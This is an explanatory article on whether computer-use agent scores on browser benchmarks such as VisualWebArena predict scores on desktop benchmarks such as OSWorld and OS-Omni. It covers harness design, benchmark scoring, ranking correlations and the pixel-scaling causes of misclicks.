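# Do web-agent benchmark results carry over to desktop tasks? Misclicks, window focus and work across applications

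## How agents are tested in a browser and on a desktop

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates the programs people use by reading the screen and issuing mouse, keyboard or other commands. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to order the cheapest red blanket in a shop or to turn a video the right way up. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a prepared starting point and an automatic check of the outcome. Some benchmarks confine the agent to a web browser. Others give it a full desktop, where the browser is one of several programs and a task may involve a spreadsheet, a mail client and a folder of files.

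*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a browser, and *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came a few months later, tests them on a desktop. In both, the agent works in a loop, receiving an observation of the computer, choosing an action, and then receiving a new observation. A layer of software between the model and the computer, called the harness, supplies the observations and carries out the actions.

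Both teams model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the usual formalism for acting on incomplete information. At step t the computer is in state s_t. The agent gets a partial observation o_t and issues an action a_t, and a transition function T: S × A → S determines the next state. The partial view is a handicap on a desktop because a screenshot leaves out minimised windows and closed files, and gives only slight cues, such as a thin blinking cursor, to which field will receive the next keystroke. The run ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.

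### What the agent sees and how it points

The DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's structured record of every element on a web page, is the most complete description of the page. It is exact but long, and much of it is irrelevant to the task.

The accessibility tree is a shorter list of on-screen controls, which browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers and other assistive software. Each entry gives a control's type, name and state, and often its position. But on a desktop, Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree usually ran to more than a million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. They kept only the visible, usable controls, and only the tag, name, text, position and size of each. After that, roughly nine in ten observations fit within about 6,000 tokens.

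A plain screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, and it works even when developers have not labeled their controls for assistive tools. It also leaves the agent with the most work, because the agent has to turn a described target, such as "the Save button", into a location on the screen, a step researchers call grounding.

In a method called Set-of-Marks, a program draws a numbered box around each control before the model receives the screenshot, and the model answers with a number. This removes most of the work of locating the control on the screen. Koh and colleagues made the boxes with a script that runs inside the web page and finds every element a user can interact with. Desktop programs don't all share a page structure that such a script could read, so Xie's team drew its boxes from the accessibility tree. The tree's quality varied with the software, and some of the marked screenshots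 had misleading boxes.

These forms differ most in how the agent specifies where to click. With numbered elements, it chooses from a list, which *WebArena* (2023), the framework on which VisualWebArena builds, treats as classification among n options. With a plain screenshot, the agent must give x and y coordinates. OSWorld's screen measures 1920 by 1080 pixels, so there are about two million possible points, of which 2,400 fall on a button 80 pixels wide and 30 high. An accessibility tree without marks falls in between, because it gives each control's position and size, and the agent calculates where to click. In one run that Xie and colleagues print, the agent finds the centre of a menu by adding half its width and half its height to the corner coordinates, 344 + 28 and 64 + 12.

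The browser doesn't require any of these choices. WebArena also lets an agent select an element by its coordinates, and a browser agent that does this has the same grounding problem as a desktop agent. Comparing browser and desktop scores therefore often also means comparing two ways of selecting elements.

### VisualWebArena

VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three websites: a classifieds site with 65,955 listings collected from Craigslist, a shop with products and pictures from Amazon, and a Reddit-style forum with 31,464 posts. The researchers host the sites themselves, which keeps the pages from changing between evaluations. Some tasks use more than one site or need a fact from a hosted copy of Wikipedia.

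Every task requires the agent to use visual information. In one, the agent has to find a garment like the one a man in a photograph is wearing and add it to a wish list. The instructions include a picture in 25.2% of the tasks. Six graduate students wrote 314 templates with slots for details such as the item and the price range, then filled the slots to make the full set of tasks. Forty-six tasks are impossible, and in those the agent has to stop and give the reason.

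The agent has twelve actions. It can click, hover over or type into a numbered element, press a key combination, scroll, go to an address, move back and forward, open, close and select tabs, and stop with an answer. It cannot drag or right-click. Koh and colleagues chose element numbers over coordinates because many models at the time had not been explicitly trained to point at fine detail, and because they wanted to test reasoning rather than mouse control. That choice suits a test of visual reasoning on the web, but it leaves out pointing at the right place on the screen, which a desktop agent working from screenshots must do at almost every step.

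Researchers still use this arrangement. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark in which an attacker adapts to the web agent under test, uses three of VisualWebArena's observation forms and its numbered actions. Its agents cannot open, close or switch tabs, which narrows the task further. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a newer web benchmark under the WebArena name.

A VisualWebArena run scores either 1 or 0. If the task is a question, the scoring script compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, looks for required words, or has a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the task is to change something, the script examines a web page at the end of the run. For the wish-list task, it loads the wish list, fetches the product picture, and uses an image model to check whether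 the picture shows a polo shirt and whether the shirt is green. Stray clicks don't affect the score as long as they don't change anything the script examines.

### OSWorld

OSWorld runs on a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer that the harness can restore to a saved state. The main set has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and another 43 tasks run on Windows for comparison. The programs are Chrome, Thunderbird (mail), VLC (media player), VS Code (code editor), GIMP (image editor), LibreOffice's spreadsheet, word processor and presentation programs, and system tools such as the terminal and file manager.

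Of the 369 tasks, 268 stay inside one application. The other 101 (27.4%) are multi-application tasks, which require passing information between programs. In one, the agent must take the pictures out of documents that arrived by email, number them, and upload them to a Google Drive folder, using Thunderbird, the word processor and Chrome. Only 46 tasks, an eighth of the set, use Chrome alone. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, mostly because they require a feature that the software has dropped or never had.

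Many runs begin partway through a piece of work, because the researchers wanted to imitate the moments when people ask for help, with a document already open and half finished. A configuration file for each task specifies which files the harness downloads, which programs it opens and how it arranges the windows. The task set has 302 distinct starting states.

The agent acts by writing short Python programs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains in its account of the benchmark that these programs call pyautogui, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. The command click(x, y) clicks at a pixel position, write('text') types at the current cursor location, and other commands drag, scroll or press key combinations. Three special replies make the harness wait, end the run as finished, or end it as impossible. One reply may contain several commands, so each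 of the fifteen steps that Xie and colleagues allowed can include a click, a line of typing and a press of Enter. The agent does not see the screen again until the whole batch has run.

The team tested agents in four observation settings: the accessibility tree, the screenshot, both together, and the screenshot with numbered marks. In the last setting, the agent may still give coordinates, for instance when the element it needs to click has no mark.

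For each OSWorld task, the researchers wrote a script that fetches a file, setting or other record from the virtual machine after the run and compares it with what the task requires. The scripts use 134 different evaluation functions in total. If the instruction was to remove Amazon's tracking data, for example, the script checks the browser for Amazon's cookies. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), OSWorld checks the final state of the machine and its applications, while VisualWebArena combines checks on the answer, the URL, the state of the page and its images.

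After an agent finishes an OSWorld task, the harness may carry out steps such as activating a particular window or saving a file, so that the scoring script can read the result. An agent that ends with the wrong window in front can still pass such a task.

### The first results

The 2024 scores are out of date, but they show how far apart the two tests started. In the first round on VisualWebArena, the best agent completed 16.37% of the tasks. It used GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, and screenshots with numbered marks. The same model reached 15.05% with an unmarked screenshot and the accessibility tree, and GPT-4 without any visual information reached 7.25%. Koh and colleagues later tested the newer GPT-4o, which reached 19.78%. Seven college students completed 88.70% of a sample of 230 tasks.

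GPT-4 had the best of the first OSWorld results, completing 12.24% of the tasks by reading the accessibility tree without screenshots. No model working from screenshots alone completed more than 5.80%. Computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.36%.

OSWorld is harder than WebArena for people too. Xie and colleagues gave annotators 100 WebArena tasks under the same conditions as the OSWorld tests. The annotators completed about 88% of them, with a median time of 35 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for an OSWorld task. Some of the gap between browser and desktop scores comes from the desktop tasks being longer.

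Numbered marks also helped less on the desktop. They raised GPT-4V's score slightly in the browser, from 15.05% to 16.37%, but on OSWorld the same model scored 11.77% with marks and 12.17% with the plain screenshot and the accessibility tree. Xie's team suspects that the number of elements is the cause, since every cell of a spreadsheet can get its own box, and adds that some tasks need a more precise position than a box can give.

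The order of the models changed as well. With marks in the browser, GPT-4o came first at 19.78%, ahead of GPT-4V at 16.37% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 11.98%. It came last with marks on OSWorld, at 4.59%, behind Gemini at 7.79% and GPT-4V at 11.77%. Three models are too few to support a general claim, and the two teams used different prompts. GPT-4o's OSWorld score also rose to 11.36% when it had the accessibility tree instead of marks. Scores on either benchmark depend on the observation setting as well as the model, so quoting a score for the model alone can mislead.

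### OSWorld-Verified

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, replaced it with a repaired version. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how roughly ten people spent about two months working on some 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checking scripts rejected correct work. For example, one task asked for the first two paragraphs of a document to be double-spaced but did not specify how to treat the empty line between them. The repaired script accepts either treatment.

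A few of the faults came from how the harness handled the keyboard. One task begins with the text cursor on the ninth line of a document, and the setup put it there by pressing the down arrow eight times. If it pressed the keys before the word processor had finished loading, the task started in the wrong state. The new version waits for the document to open.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the scoring scripts and left the task descriptions alone, to keep new scores as comparable as possible with earlier ones. It also moved the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines run at once and an evaluation that used to take more than ten hours takes minutes. Developers who want a place on the verified leaderboard now have the maintainers run their agent. The best system at the relaunch completed 60.76% of the tasks. The repaired version has a new name but replaced the old one in the same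 online repository, so "OSWorld score" can refer to either. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page, evaluators may drop eight Google Drive tasks that can fail to start, and report on 361 tasks instead of 369.

The repairs did not remove every scoring error. Dong and colleagues re-examined 57 runs that OSWorld-Verified had recorded as failures and judged ten of those verdicts wrong. In eight the agent had done the task, and in two the task itself was broken. They also found three wrong verdicts among 23 recorded failures on VisualWebArena. Both samples are small and contain no recorded successes, so they cannot be used to estimate how often failed runs are scored as successes. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a successor with 108 much longer tasks, each graded against many weighted checkpoints.

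### One command through both harnesses

In VisualWebArena, the agent receives the marked screenshot and a text list of the page's elements. In a worked example from Koh and colleagues' prompt, the agent has to search for a guitar, and the search box is listed as element 5, an empty input field. The agent replies `type [5] [guitar] [1]`. The harness finds element 5, enters the word and, because of the final 1, presses Enter. The agent can still name the wrong element, but it doesn't have to locate the box on the page or put the cursor in it, so its text can't end up between two fields or in another program.

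In OSWorld's screenshot setting, the elements on screen have no numbered labels, so the prompt tells the agent to work out the coordinates itself and to take care that they are right. The agent has to write something like `click(640, 180)`, then `write('guitar')`, then `press('enter')`. The `write` command doesn't specify a target, so the operating system sends the keystrokes to whichever control has window focus. If the click misses, the text can go to the wrong control.

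Xie and colleagues print a spreadsheet run with exactly this pattern. The agent has to fill in the cities where conferences took place. It clicks at (319, 222), meaning to select cell C2, types "Scottsdale" and presses Enter. Its clicks for C3, C4 and C16 have y-coordinates of 268, 289 and 541, so each row is 21 pixels tall and C2 is at about 247. The first click probably landed on the header row, so the city's name probably went there too. The run failed. In another run, which succeeded, the agent clicks in the middle of the screen only to give the terminal focus before typing a command.

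With numbered marks on the desktop, the agent can write `click(tag_2)`, and the harness converts the mark into coordinates. Typing is still a separate command without a target, so the agent must make sure the right element has focus. Some browser harnesses also leave this to the agent. The *Action space* of BrowserGym, a software library for testing web agents, includes a command that inserts text into whichever element currently has focus.

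| Job | VisualWebArena, numbered marks | OSWorld, numbered marks | OSWorld, screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the control's position | Harness | Harness, where a mark exists | Agent |
| Put the cursor in the text field | Harness | Agent, by clicking the mark | Agent, by clicking at coordinates |
| Press Enter after typing | Harness, by default | Agent | Agent |
| Switch to another tab or window | Harness, from a tab number | Agent | Agent |
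| Make the result readable for scoring | Harness | Harness, on some tasks | Harness, on some tasks |

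## Do browser scores predict desktop scores?

The claim that browser results carry over to the desktop can mean three things. The simplest is that an agent completes about the same share of browser and desktop tasks. Testing this requires running the same agent in the same harness on browser and desktop tasks that people find equally hard. Otherwise, a lower desktop score may only mean that the desktop tasks are longer.

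The claim can also be that the better of two browser agents is the better desktop agent too, whatever their exact scores. Testing this requires many agents, each scored on both browser and desktop tasks under the same conditions. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 when both tests rank the agents in the same order and is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

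The claim can also mean that training an agent on web tasks makes it better at desktop tasks. Scores of finished models can't establish this, because their developers may have trained them on both. Researchers would need to train a model on browser tasks alone and measure its desktop performance before and after. They would also need to give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training, to show that the browser tasks caused any improvement.

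### Paired scores from developers

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (January 2025) gives early browser and desktop scores for an agent that worked from screenshots with a virtual mouse and keyboard. It completed 58.1% of the tasks on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld. People complete 78.2% and 72.4%, so the agent reached about 74% of the human rate in the browser and 53% on the desktop. The desktop was harder for it even after allowing for how hard people find the tasks.

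The same agent completed 87.0% of the tasks on WebVoyager, which are mostly simple errands on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps. Its scores differed more between the two browser tests, WebVoyager and WebArena (29 points), than between WebArena and the desktop test, OSWorld (20 points).

The test conditions differed slightly between benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025), the agent had up to 200 steps and one attempt per task by default. On WebArena, the prompt included tips for each website, such as which menu lists all the product reviews. On OSWorld, it included passwords and general advice, such as copying and pasting long text instead of retyping it. OpenAI also removed 35 broken tasks from WebVoyager and moved the Ubuntu dock to the right side of the screen because this slightly improved the results.

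Two comparison tables from 2026 list OSWorld scores alongside scores on a different web test, BrowseComp, which consists of research questions whose answers are hard to find online. An agent can do well on BrowseComp by searching and reading, without filling in a form, so the test measures something rather different from VisualWebArena. The June figures below come from a table that the trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents. The September figures come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

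| Date | Agent | Web test | Desktop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | WebArena 58.1%, WebVoyager 87.0% | OSWorld 38.1% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | BrowseComp 88.0% | OSWorld-Verified 85.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | BrowseComp 87.9% | OSWorld-Verified 85.4% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | BrowseComp 84.4% | OSWorld-Verified 78.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | BrowseComp 84.3% | OSWorld-Verified 83.4% |
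| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | BrowseComp 91.5% | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, 72.6% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | BrowseComp 90.8% | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, 70.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | BrowseComp 90.4% | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, 65.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are practically tied on BrowseComp but almost five points apart on the desktop. The three models in the September rows rank in the same order on both tests, but first and last are only 1.1 points apart on BrowseComp, compared with 6.9 on OSWorld 2.0. BrowseComp scores this close together give little basis for predicting desktop scores.

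Scores differ more on a test that involves operating web pages. *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, from Browser Use, the company behind an open-source library for browser agents, reports results on 100 tasks that include forms, downloads and changing pages on live websites. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, completed 80.0% of them. GPT-5.5 came second, 12 points behind. Fable 5 also leads GPT-5.5 on OSWorld-Verified, by 85.0% to 78.7%, though these scores come from separate reports. In its September announcement, OpenAI mentions Mind2Web, a test of operating websites, but says only that tasks on it now finish 1.9 times faster.

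### How testing conditions change the scores

The step budget can change how two models compare. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 46.7% with 150 steps and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 20.3%. With 500 steps they are nearly level, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 could issue several actions in each step and Opus 4.7 only one, so GPT-5.5 could do more in the same number of steps.

Differences between benchmark versions also make scores hard to compare. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 38.1% on the original OSWorld with 200 steps. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists it at 31.3% on the repaired version with 50 steps. Both the tasks and the step budget changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

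The harness and the number of runs also vary. Steel.dev, which keeps leaderboards of agent scores, notes that Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified with its own revised harness, 100 steps and five runs. OpenAI's 2025 figures came from single attempts, and its September 2026 table gives each model's best score at any reasoning effort. Desktop agents can complete some tasks by running code instead of using the interface, which a browser harness may not allow.

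### Current desktop scores

Top scores on OSWorld-Verified are close to the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 83.5% in June 2026, and by July the best agents had passed 85%, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026). In August an agent from the Chinese company Shizai Intelligence ranked first on the benchmark, completing 90.2% of 361 tasks, according to a Hangzhou news story, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026). The second-placed agent scored 83.6%. That is lower than what Anthropic reported for its newest models at the time, so the ranking apparently didn't include them. Shizai's founder credits the harness, which divides up tasks, calls tools and recovers from errors, more than the underlying model.

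OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, leaves agents much more room to improve. It has two scores that are easy to confuse. According to Epoch AI, full completion counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets no credit for that task in full completion but 96% in the partial score. When XLANG Lab introduced the benchmark in June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%.

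The much higher scores that followed in August include partial credit. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Simular's agent Sai could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help, and compared its score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.57%. But Steel.dev lists Sai's 73.0% as partial credit and its full-completion score as 28.25%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is also partial credit, and Steel.dev describes its full-completion score as unpublished. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reported Sai's result itself.

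Of the results published by early September, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest on both measures, with a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%, which leaves more than half of the tasks unfinished. Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading for this run, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others, and the effect may be large. The software company Tabbit gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5 as 75.4%, five points above the 70.2% that OpenAI lists for the same model under the official settings, on the subset of tasks that work offline. Taking five points off Fable 5.1's partial score would put it level with Sai and GPT-6 Astra. Its lead in full completion is wider, but that measure may be more sensitive to the grading, because a change to a single checkpoint can turn a failed task into a complete one.

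### One harness for web and desktop

Most of the pairs above mix the effect of the environment with differences in harness, budget and task difficulty. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) removed several of these differences by testing nine models in the same way on six platforms. It has 48 tasks each for the web, Windows, Linux, macOS, Android and iOS, and another 12 that combine a desktop with an Android phone. Agents receive only screenshots, including those from their three most recent steps, and have at most 300 steps on the single-platform tasks. They use the same kinds of mouse and keyboard commands everywhere, which the harness translates for each system. A script then checks the files and records that the agent leaves behind.

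The team also tried to make the platforms equally difficult. Annotators compared how many steps a person would need on each platform and revised tasks when the counts differed too much. The team wrote 18 programs, including a shop, a bank and a spreadsheet, so that tasks wouldn't depend on real accounts or on websites that might change. These programs appear in 180 of the 300 tasks. People take an average of 67.5 steps per task, compared with 15 on OSWorld.

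The results for the web and the three desktop systems are below. The last column is a plain average of the three desktop scores.

| Agent | Web | Linux | Windows | macOS | Desktop average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9% | 74.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 89.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.3% | 95.8% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.8% | 85.4% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 67.4% |
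| GLM-5.3-753B | 45.8% | 68.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 27.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.9% | 62.5% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each platform has 48 tasks, so one task is worth 2.1 points and a score around 75% has a standard error of about six points. Small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

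### Success rates do not carry over

People complete between 75% and 80% of the tasks on all four platforms, but the agents' scores vary far more. GPT-6 Astra's web score of 87.5% is close to its Linux score but 37.5 points higher than its macOS score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores much lower on the web (22.9%) than on Linux (62.5%). Every agent that completes more than a few tasks does better on Linux than on the web, and nearly all of them do worse on macOS. A single "desktop score" is therefore misleading, because scores differ at least as much between desktop systems as they do between those systems and the web.

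The web and Linux tasks may also be more alike than their names suggest. The web tasks run in Chrome on the same Ubuntu machine as the Linux tasks, and nine of the team's own programs, including a mail client and a word processor, run in a browser on that machine.

The Linux scores may be high partly because agents are familiar with the desktop setup. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *OSWorld-Pro* that training environments mostly use Ubuntu with its standard GNOME desktop, as OSWorld does. They tested agents on 305 longer desktop tasks and used a language model to judge the intermediate goals. They also included other versions of Linux and other desktop layouts.

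MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, completes 75.2% of the tasks on OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 drops much less, from 83.4% to 77.7%, so the gap between the two models grows from eight points to 49. MiniMax M3 completes 40.2% of the tasks that use less common programs but only 10.1% of those with unfamiliar Linux systems, which fits the familiarity explanation. OSWorld-Pro also has longer tasks that use more applications, and it scores them differently, so familiarity can't account for the whole drop.

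Desktop scores don't carry over to web tasks either. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 tasks in Salesforce, a web-based system in which companies keep customer records, to test agents that did well on OSWorld. A typical task is to set up a sales territory with given selection rules, which takes a person 31 steps over eight pages. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed 16.0% of the tasks, about half the 31.3% it completed on OSWorld-Verified with the same 50-step limit. Two smaller models with published weights, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B, completed 2.67% and 0.67%. Dai and colleagues found that the main causes of failure were poor planning and clicks at the wrong coordinates.

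SCUBA also separates the effect of the harness from that of the tasks, because it tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same tasks with two harnesses. The model completed 34.67% of them with a browser harness that supplied numbered marks and text from the DOM, and 27.0% with only screenshots of the whole desktop. Part of the browser harness's modest advantage came from the researchers' changes to the code that finds elements on a Salesforce page. The original code missed some types of element, which made many tasks impossible. When the agents also received a recording of a person doing the same or a similar task, the screenshot version scored slightly higher, at 47.69% against 46.15%.

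A browser success rate is a poor estimate of a desktop success rate, and it can be too high or too low. The OSWorld-Pro results suggest that one desktop score may also be a poor estimate of another.

### Rankings carry over roughly

The agents' ranking carries over from web to desktop better than their scores do. Across the nine models in OS-Omni, the rank correlation between the web score and the desktop average is 0.93. It is 0.97 for Linux alone, 0.89 for Windows and 0.88 for macOS. The three strongest agents on the web are also the three strongest on every desktop system, and the three Qwen models are at or near the bottom everywhere.

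Much of that correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Without the three Qwen models, it falls to 0.77. Among the leaders, GPT-6 Astra comes first on the web and on Windows, Gemini 4 Argon on Linux, and Claude Opus 5.5 on macOS. Someone choosing between Gemini and Claude for Mac work based on web scores would pick Gemini, which completed 19 of the 48 macOS tasks, over Claude, which completed 26. Among the lower-scoring models, GLM-5.3 scores twice as high as DeepSeek on the web but about a quarter as high on Windows.

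The other pairs fit this pattern. GPT-5.5 trails Claude Fable 5 on both live websites and OSWorld-Verified, and the September table ranks the models in the same order on browser and desktop tasks. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ on the desktop even though their BrowseComp scores are too close to separate them, and in 2024 GPT-4o with numbered marks ranked first of three models in the browser and last on OSWorld. A large browser lead is reasonable evidence of a desktop lead, but a lead of a few points is not.

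### Whether training gains carry over

Newer models tend to do better on both browser and desktop benchmarks. OpenAI's 2025 agent raised the best result for agents with a general screen-and-mouse interface from 36.2% to 58.1% on WebArena and from 22.0% to 38.1% on OSWorld. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, and its partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was 6.9 points higher.

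These figures can't show that progress in the browser leads to progress on the desktop. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra came from work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and that it trained the model specifically for professional environments. Any of these could have raised the desktop score without help from web training. Better general reasoning could also have raised both scores, in which case training on more web tasks might not improve desktop performance.

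MiniMax M3 gives reason to doubt that browser scores predict desktop scores. It scored high on OSWorld but not on other Linux desktops, which are far more like OSWorld than a web page is. However, this comparison is between finished models, as are those by OpenAI, Shen and colleagues, and Dai and colleagues. None of those three reports training a model on browser tasks alone and then testing it on a desktop.

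## Why a click lands in the wrong place

A misclick is a click that lands outside the intended control. When an agent works from screenshots, any step between capturing the screen and clicking can shift the click. The harness captures the screen and shrinks the image to a size the model accepts. The model outputs coordinates, the harness converts them back to the scale of the real screen, and the operating system clicks there.

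### From screenshot to click

Errors can begin with the screenshot. Some browser harnesses capture only the web page, and according to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), this leaves out certain drop-down menus because the operating system draws them. The agent then appears to fail at a simple choice because it was never shown the menu.

High-resolution monitors cause a different error. Buttons and text would be tiny at full resolution, so the operating system enlarges everything, for example to 150%. Programs then often give positions in logical pixels, each 1.5 physical pixels wide and high, while a screenshot usually records physical pixels. A button at (900, 600) in the screenshot is therefore at (600, 400) in logical pixels. If the harness sends 900 and 600 to a function that expects logical pixels, the operating system multiplies both by 1.5,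 and the click lands at physical pixel (1350, 900), which is 450 pixels too far right and 300 too low.

This error grows with distance from the top left corner. A click on a button at (30, 20) would be off by only 15 pixels horizontally and 10 vertically and might still hit, so a quick test in that corner can miss the fault. Apple's Retina screens have a ratio of 2. For these screens, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, advises halving either the size of the screenshot or the coordinates that the model returns.

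The harness may also have to shrink the screenshot, depending on the model. The Claude 4.6 family accepts up to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. OSWorld's screen has about two million pixels, so its screenshots must be reduced to roughly 1430 by 804. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept about 3.75 million pixels, which is enough for OSWorld's screen but not for a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160).

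Small controls lose detail when a screenshot is shrunk. In an example from Anthropic, a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K monitor is only about 5 pixels wide after the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 by 720. Anthropic's older interface also shrank oversized screenshots without notifying the harness, and Anthropic calls the resulting mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. Its current interface rejects such screenshots with an error. OpenAI recommends a setting that preserves the original resolution, but its interface can still resize a screenshot that exceeds the model's limits.

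The model then has to find the control and give its coordinates. Anthropic found that clicks are more accurate when the instruction comes before the screenshot in the prompt. In its internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus was better at reasoning. A browser test where the model picks a numbered element could therefore rank these two models differently from a desktop test that requires coordinates.

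When the harness shrinks a screenshot, the model's coordinates refer to the smaller picture, so the harness has to multiply them by the ratio of screen size to picture size. If it shrinks OSWorld's 1920 by 1080 screen to 1430 by 804 and doesn't convert the coordinates, a click meant for (1600, 900) lands near (1192, 670). If the picture's proportions also change, the horizontal and vertical coordinates need different factors. Squeezing the same screen into 1024 by 768 requires a factor of 1.875 horizontally and about 1.41 vertically. Rounding adds a much smaller error. After threefold shrinking, whole-number coordinates can reach only every third pixel of the screen.

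Finally, the operating system moves the pointer and clicks. OpenAI's sample code for Linux does this with xdotool, a program that imitates mouse and keyboard input. The click goes to whatever is on top at that spot on the screen, so a notification that has just appeared can receive it. A click in the right place can also have the wrong effect. If a script fails while it is holding down Ctrl, the next click becomes a Ctrl+click, which opens a link in a new tab, so one version of OpenAI's code releases the key even after an error.

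The pattern of misses helps developers find the cause. Anthropic attributes clicks that are always off in the same direction to wrong scaling, and near misses to tiny controls, lost detail or distorted proportions. If the agent clicks a different control altogether, the instruction may be ambiguous or similar controls may be nearby.

### How the size of a control affects the hit rate

Wrong scaling shifts clicks predictably, while the model's own errors vary from click to click. To estimate how much that variation matters, suppose the agent aims at the centre of a control w pixels wide and h pixels high. Its horizontal and vertical errors are assumed to be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation s. The click hits if the horizontal error is within ±w/2 and the vertical error is within ±h/2.

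The probability that a normal error stays within k standard deviations is erf(k/√2), where erf is the error function. Here k is w/(2s) horizontally and h/(2s) vertically. Since the errors are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

P(hit) = erf(w / (2√2 s)) × erf(h / (2√2 s))

All lengths are in screen pixels, so shrinking the picture increases s. When the harness reduces a 4K screen to 1280 by 720, it shrinks the picture threefold, so a typical error of 2 pixels in the picture becomes 6 pixels on the screen. For an icon of 16 by 16 pixels, each of the two probabilities is then 0.82, and the agent hits the icon about 67% of the time. It hits a button of 120 by 32 pixels about 99% of the time.

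| Control on the screen | No shrinking, s = 2 | Twofold, s = 4 | Threefold, s = 6 | Fourfold, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon, 16 × 16 | over 99% | 91% | 67% | 47% |
| Icon, 24 × 24 | over 99% | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| Button, 120 × 32 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative, because the 2-pixel error is an assumption and not a measurement of any model. They show why an agent with the same aim can be reliable on ordinary buttons and unreliable on toolbar icons. A constant offset causes more misses. If every click also lands 8 pixels too far right, the hit rate for the 16-pixel icon falls from 67% to about 41%.

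The formula leaves out errors where the agent chooses the wrong control. An agent that mistakes one icon for another may click the exact centre of the wrong one. The click's distance from the right icon then depends on the program's layout, not on s.

### Grounding tests on single screenshots

Grounding tests count poor aim and choosing the wrong control as the same error. The model gets one screenshot and one instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and must give a point to click. The answer is correct if the point falls inside a box that annotators drew around the right control.

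ScreenSpot, a widely used test of this kind, has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots from phones, websites and desktop programs. Its successor, ScreenSpot-v2, has the same number of instructions with corrected labels, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Many agents now do well on both.

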